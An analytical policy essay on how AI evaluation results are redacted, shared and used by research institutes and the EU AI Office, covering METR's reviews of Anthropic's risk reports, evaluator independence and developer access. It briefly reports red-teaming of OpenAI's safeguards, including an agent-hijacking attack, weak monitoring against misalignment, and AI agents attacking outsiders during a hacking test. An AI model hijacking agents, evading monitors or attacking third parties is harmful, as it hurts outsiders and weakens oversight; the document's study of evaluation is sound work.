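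The main difference between ISED's proposal and Measure 10.2 is that ISED's list doesn't include commercial secrets. This affects much of what companies would like to remove. For example, the details of a new training method may help competitors without helping a terrorist. Under ISED's principles, an evaluator would need some other reason to leave those details out, although evaluators who sign agreements with developers often can't follow the principles in full.

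The joint British and American report on Kimi K3 gives the scores and the limits of the test but doesn't reveal the private tasks, which protects the test. It also refers to the American models only as a group, so readers can see that Kimi K3 trailed the best of them but not which ones those were or how much they differed. Agreements with the models' developers may explain the grouping.

CAISI has stopped publishing its research, so the usual contrast between an open research institute and a secretive regulator is out of date on this point. Americans may now learn more about an American model from a summary published for the EU than from their own government.

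### When the missing part matters

An edited version of a report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Some direct evidence of this comes from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, because Anthropic let METR read the internal version, which contained material that the public version left out.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against human intentions was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough. They had less confidence in the safeguards. Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public could have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk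 for the wrong reason. That matters for the next model, which will be more capable and may have the same monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto this review or cut parts of it. It made no cuts, and Jurkovic and colleagues didn't change any conclusion before publication.

A second example is the estimate of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's report. The public version put the effect at "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Anyone using two as a threshold would conclude from the public version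 that it had not been reached, although the private version left that open. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public saw much less of the evidence behind METR's own estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a commercial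 reason, but also a safety reason for anyone worried about a race between companies. METR could publish its main estimate, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but readers can't fully check how METR reached it.

Anthropic had loosened some of its terms three weeks before that assessment came out. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reported that six METR staff now have nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis. But even without a veto, a company that can redact a report can keep the most useful evidence out of it.

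METR partly remedies this by telling readers whether the redactions matter. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states at the start that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. In the later work on Anthropic, METR had the right to disclose that the company had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. Readers then know how much to discount the public version, although they still can't see the redacted evidence.

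These cases show that edited reports can mislead even when the company is unusually willing to let outsiders compare the two versions. They involve only one company's report and one outside evaluator, so they don't establish how often edited reports mislead.

### What separate versions can solve

Dangerous detail is the easiest problem to handle. An official judging a hacking test may need to read the transcript of a successful attack, but the public can learn most of what it needs from the number of attempts, the success rate and a description of the target. The restricted version and the public version can both be honest, and a research institute and a regulator could use the same rules for writing them.

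Keeping tasks out of training data is nearly as manageable. The AI Office can show them to outside experts, hold some in reserve and replace any that become too widely known. This costs money, but every audience can still get the information it needs.

A research institute has good reason to tell a provider about a weakness immediately, but an enforcement official might prefer to wait, because the provider could fix the weakness and then deny that it had been serious. If the Office first secures the transcripts and has the provider preserve the tested version of the model, it can warn the provider the same day without losing its evidence.

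A provider defending itself against a large fine has a strong claim to have its best engineers examine the evidence, but the Office has an equally good reason to keep its test tasks from them. Having outside experts examine the evidence instead reduces the conflict but can't remove it. If the case depends on a few tasks, the Commission should probably show those to the company and accept that it can't use them again, a choice research institutes seldom face.

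Commercial secrecy is the other real conflict. The AI Office can read an unredacted Model Report but the public can't, so the public has to trust the Office, the provider or an outside evaluator to say whether the redactions matter. Measure 10.2 doesn't require anyone to tell them. A short statement from an independent reader of the full report, like the ones METR publishes, would take very little work and reveal no secrets. It would be most useful when the reader disagreed with the provider, but the provider would then be least willing to allow it.

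## Whether one body, or one set of results, can serve both purposes

The cheapest arrangement would be to test each model once and let everybody use the result. Suppose UK AISI runs the 100 imaginary hacking tasks on a new model before release. The model solves 81, compared with 62 in the provider's own test. The institute wanted to track progress in hacking, the provider needs to write a Model Report, and the AI Office may want to know why the provider's figure is so low. Whether the institute's result can serve all three purposes depends largely on what the institute and the provider agree before the test.

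### What a research result needs before it can count

Appendix 3.5 of the Code, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a provider to have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test a model. A provider is exempt only if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", or if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

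UK AISI and CAISI could probably fill this role. An evaluator needs expertise in the risk, experience testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it sees. It must not depend on the provider financially, operationally or through its management, and the provider must not control its conclusions. Taxpayers fund both institutes, so they are financially independent of providers. Their operational independence is less clear, because neither can test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. But every outside evaluator needs that access, so counting it as operational dependence would disqualify all of them.

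The Code defines independence only as independence from the provider. CAISI would therefore still count as independent if the White House told it which models to test and what to withhold. An EU official might reasonably worry more about that political control than about a consultancy fee from the provider.

The test itself has to meet the same standards as the provider's own, including state-of-the-art elicitation and enough time. A short research test can be good evidence that a model is dangerous but poor evidence that it is safe. If UK AISI had the model for only eight days, the provider would have trouble relying on a reassuring result. But if a model solved 81 tasks in a rushed test, and the transcripts show no cheating or leaked answers, then it can solve those tasks, and more time would probably have raised its score.

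Whether results can be shared also depends on which model the institute tested. In a risk assessment, the Code's term "model" covers the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and the widely used ones. Institutes often test a snapshot that the developer then trains further. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which the tested version bears little relation to the one the public uses. The provider could reduce this problem by recording exactly which weights it made available and what it changed afterwards. The institute could also rerun a few dozen tasks on the final version, which would reveal a large change but not a small one.

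#### Whether a provider can leave out a bad result

A provider that got 62 might prefer not to mention the 81. If it had appointed UK AISI under Appendix 3.5, it would have to include any available report from the institute, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If the institute had tested the model under a separate research agreement, that rule wouldn't apply, but the provider would still have to report all relevant evaluation results, and "all" most naturally includes results it didn't produce itself. The AI Office could also ask directly about outside tests, and an incomplete answer could lead to a fine.

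The Code treats government advice separately. The provider's framework must describe whether and how outsiders, including governments, influence its decisions to release models, and the Model Report must say whether they influenced the decision about that particular model. If a warning from UK AISI persuaded a company to delay a launch, the AI Office should therefore hear about it even if the institute never published a score.

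Research that isn't about a particular model is much easier to reuse. UK AISI's finding that hacking scores keep rising with larger token budgets applies to every provider's tests, and the AI Office can use it without getting anyone's consent or matching model versions.

#### Using a result in a Commission case

A published score of 81 could prompt the AI Office to ask questions, but it would be weak evidence for a fine without the transcripts. UK AISI could volunteer them. But anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for proceedings agrees, under Article 9 of the European Commission's Regulation 2026/1755, that the provider's side may get access to them. The confidentiality rules limit who would read the private tasks in the transcripts, but the institute would still risk exposing them for another body's case. Its agreement with the developer might also prevent it from sharing the transcripts.

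CAISI's results would be harder to use because the centre has stopped publishing its research and part of the American testing process is now classified.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have relied on either institute's results in a case so far. But in October 2026 the Commission's Henna Virkkunen again listed external evaluation among the subjects of its information requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Outsiders can't easily tell whether a provider has cited an institute in a Model Report, since the public gets a summary at most.

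### Testers who know the developers well

If the Commission wants to use an institute's people and not just its results, it can appoint them as independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Article 4 of the regulation lets it recruit experts through an open call, keep a standing list, hold a public tender, or directly appoint members of the Scientific Panel. Article 3 lists what the Commission must consider when it judges their independence, and the list is longer than the Code's:

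| Fact about the tester | Evaluator chosen by a provider, under the Code | Expert appointed by the Commission, under Article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Shares owners, managers, staff or resources with the provider | Excluded if this makes it dependent on the provider or lets the provider control its conclusions | Commission must consider it |
| Had a contract with the provider in the past 12 months | Same test | Commission must consider it |
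| Had a contract with another provider in the past 12 months | Not mentioned | Commission must consider it |
| Has evaluated models for the Commission before | Not mentioned | Commission must consider it |
| Takes instructions from a government | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

None of these facts automatically excludes an expert from a Commission appointment. The 12-month period is a minimum, so the Commission can look further back. A provider can object to an expert, but the Commission may end the appointment on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert doesn't meet the criteria. This strict standard should stop providers from turning every evaluation into a dispute about the testers.

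Read strictly, Article 3 favours people with little previous work in the field. UK AISI has agreements with several leading developers, and the regulation doesn't distinguish an unpaid agreement to test a model from a lucrative consultancy contract. The assessment must even cover earlier work for the Commission, although the article is about independence from providers. The Commission has enough discretion to interpret the article sensibly. An unpaid agreement with every major company gives a tester no reason to favour one of them, though the tester may have reason to stay on good terms with them all.

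#### What close work is good for

Institutes can test models better when they work closely with developers. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave UK AISI non-public access for its tests of the safeguards in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. This included the written reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse, and versions of the models without the usual refusals. The institute found more than a dozen weaknesses, which led OpenAI to change its products, its enforcement and the training of its filters. CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to build an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI released fixes within one working day. Testers with an ordinary customer account would probably have missed much of this.

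The same work could create a conflict of interest in a compliance case. Suppose UK AISI recommends a filter, the provider installs it, and a year later the Commission asks the institute whether the provider's safeguards were state of the art. The institute would be assessing its own advice. The Code's definition of independence would hardly cover this conflict, because the institute doesn't depend on the provider for money. A reasonable solution is for the institute to report on how well the model can hack and for somebody else to judge the filter.

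The AI Office is developing a more detailed way to judge the evaluators whom providers choose. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for scoring these evaluators' qualifications and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The experts were mostly positive but had some concerns, and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and management independence. The Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) for the workshop kept the proposal separate from the rules for experts whom the Commission appoints itself, so an evaluator could pass one assessment and fail the other.

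The Office wants evaluators to be free from the provider's "influence", while the Code only rules out dependence and control. Someone who has spent six months repairing safeguards with a company's engineers may not depend on the company but could easily have absorbed its view of the problem. A score can reflect this better than a pass-or-fail test. But if the Office adds the scores together, great expertise could make up for poor independence, so it should probably set a minimum for each.

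The problem is greater with embedded evaluators, who work inside a company for an extended period with access like an employee's. The Office plans a workshop on them in January 2027. In the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November, the Office asks whether evaluators need cooling-off periods and rotation, how to count experience covered by confidentiality agreements, and who should grade the evaluators. The Office suggests that it could do the grading.

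More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, some of whom run evaluation groups, have signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have the same access as a company's highly privileged employees and to keep full editorial control. They also want no AI company to own or govern an evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make its payment depend on what it finds. So the signatories don't think that working closely with a company is enough to disqualify a tester, and a publicly funded institute meets the financial conditions better than most private groups do. For a legal finding, a cooling-off period also seems necessary, so that someone who worked alongside the provider's risk team until June isn't evaluating its model for the Commission in July.

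### Whether fines make developers share less

A developer has reason to be careful with a tester that can punish it. A hypothetical provider with a turnover of €30 billion could face a fine of up to €900 million. If showing an awkward result to a research institute raised the chance of the maximum fine by one percentage point, the expected cost would be €9 million. Free testing may not be worth that much to the company, and its lawyers would want to review everything before the company shared it. Concealment is also risky, since the regulator may find out anyway, but people under deadline pressure often give that risk too little weight.

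The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute that studies AI's effects on society, argued nearly the opposite in May 2024. It said that voluntary testing without legal powers gives the public too little assurance. Companies could refuse access, and when they granted it, testers could usually only send prompts to the model and couldn't inspect the training data. Testers also couldn't stop a release if they found something alarming. The Ada Lovelace Institute compared this to testing new drugs by standards that the drug company alone had written. It wanted UK AISI to have the power to compel access and block the release of unsafe models. It estimated that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run.

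#### The record on voluntary access

Voluntary access started poorly. After the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government announced that leading companies would let it test models before release. The exact commitments were apparently never made public. By the following spring, only Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not, according to a Politico report cited in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. In its own 2024 account, AISI described "real engagement" from the companies but mentioned only one model it had tested before release.

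Access then improved a great deal. Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute in August 2024, as Axios' *AI giants pledge to share new models with feds* (2024) reported. OpenAI's later cooperation on GPT-5 went well beyond sending prompts. The Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint about shallow access is therefore partly out of date, though its complaint about refusals has held up better.

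On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a limited group of partners without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says the Financial Times described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. That description overlooks the refusals of 2024. Anthropic didn't explain its decision, but UK officials suspected that the company was aligning itself with the Trump administration. OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

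Later that month the White House asked both companies to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had checked them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation "because they're American companies". By 12 October the UK government had regained access through negotiation. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models but wouldn't promise that the arrangement was permanent.

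UK AISI has never been able to fine anyone, yet developers have sometimes refused it access, so a lack of enforcement powers doesn't guarantee it. Nobody has tried the British arrangement with fines, so it's possible that developers would have refused more often if the institute could impose them. But in the best-documented dispute, over the White House's request, the obstacle was a foreign government.

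That also complicates the Ada Lovelace Institute's remedy. A British law could make access a condition of selling in a market of nearly 70 million people, but a company facing contrary demands from London and Washington might delay selling in Britain, or not sell there at all. The institute did recommend aligning the rules with the US and the EU, which looked more achievable in 2024. UK AISI still has no power to compel anyone, and the institute has kept pressing for legislation. In August 2025 it proposed five tests for a planned AI bill and called for rules closer to those in aviation and pharmaceuticals, according to MLex's *UK AI bill must address who defines AI safety, think tank says* (2025).

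#### The AI Office as a test case

The AI Office offers the best evidence on the effect of fines, because it is a regulator and also takes part in the Network. Its experience so far supports both sides of the argument over whether fines discourage developers from sharing information. Six large American and European developers signed the Code about a year before the Commission could fine them, which committed them to sending the Office unredacted Model Reports. The prospect of fines did not stop them from agreeing to share this information, but they could have expected more questions if they hadn't signed.

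The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's hacking incidents didn't satisfy the Office. The companies may have volunteered less because the Office can punish them, or they may have been reasonably open and the Office needed more. The public can't tell which, because it can't compare the documents with what either company would have told UK AISI.

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also had trouble getting access, though it can't fine AI providers. According to The Next Web, it began testing Mythos 5 in September only after months of talks, and still had no access to Mythos 5.1 then. The Next Web also mentions temporary American export restrictions that cut off foreign users of Mythos 5 in June. These may explain part of the delay, so ENISA's wait is poor evidence about whether the power to fine affects access.

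The AI Office can demand documents and access, so it doesn't need a provider's goodwill to test a model. Goodwill matters more for information that nobody knows to ask for. Under the Code, a provider must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model within five days. After a near miss, it must update its Model Report only if the event materially undermines its reasons for thinking the risk acceptable, and an engineer who is uneasy about a strange transcript needn't tell anyone. The Code states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but this doesn't stop the Commission from using the report as evidence.

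Within the Network, the Office's two roles have caused no visible trouble. It ran hacking tests with UK AISI and Australia in 2025, but it had no enforcement powers then, and the models were open, so no developer had to agree to the tests. A closed model that a company has shown to UK AISI in confidence would be a harder case. The company would want to know before the test whether the transcripts could reach the Office. Members can avoid most of this problem by sharing methods freely but passing on unpublished results about a named model only with the company's consent.

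Aviation separates the two roles more cleanly. Under the international rules for air accidents, Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, investigators aim only to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes, while the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the safety rules. Pilots and airlines can then speak more openly, which is the argument for keeping UK AISI's kind of work away from the AI Office's. But air accident investigators, though separate from the enforcer, have legal powers to secure the wreckage and the flight recorders, so they don't need an airline's permission. A crash is also hard to hide, whereas a dangerous AI ability can go unnoticed inside a company until somebody tests for it. And UK AISI would have been a poor choice to investigate alone when AI agents attacked outsiders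 during a hacking test, because it was running the test itself.

#### Doing both jobs in one office

Even if developers told a regulator everything, one body might not have time for both jobs. When the Commission published the Code in July 2025, the chairs and vice-chairs who had led the drafting of its Safety and Security chapter warned that the AI Office's staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. As a result, nobody had the job of following frontier AI development and working out what it meant for the Office. In their statement, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, they proposed a separate technical foresight unit. They also warned that without faster hiring and better pay, many of the best specialists would go to UK AISI. The Office has since gained enforcement powers and taken on two difficult inquiries, and open-ended research is usually the easiest work to postpone.

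A separate research unit inside the Office would protect some of that time, and it could work with UK AISI on new methods, much as Thurnherr and colleagues suggested. It would do less to reassure developers, because if the unit's researchers found that a provider had broken the law, the Commission could hardly promise that its enforcement staff would ignore the finding.
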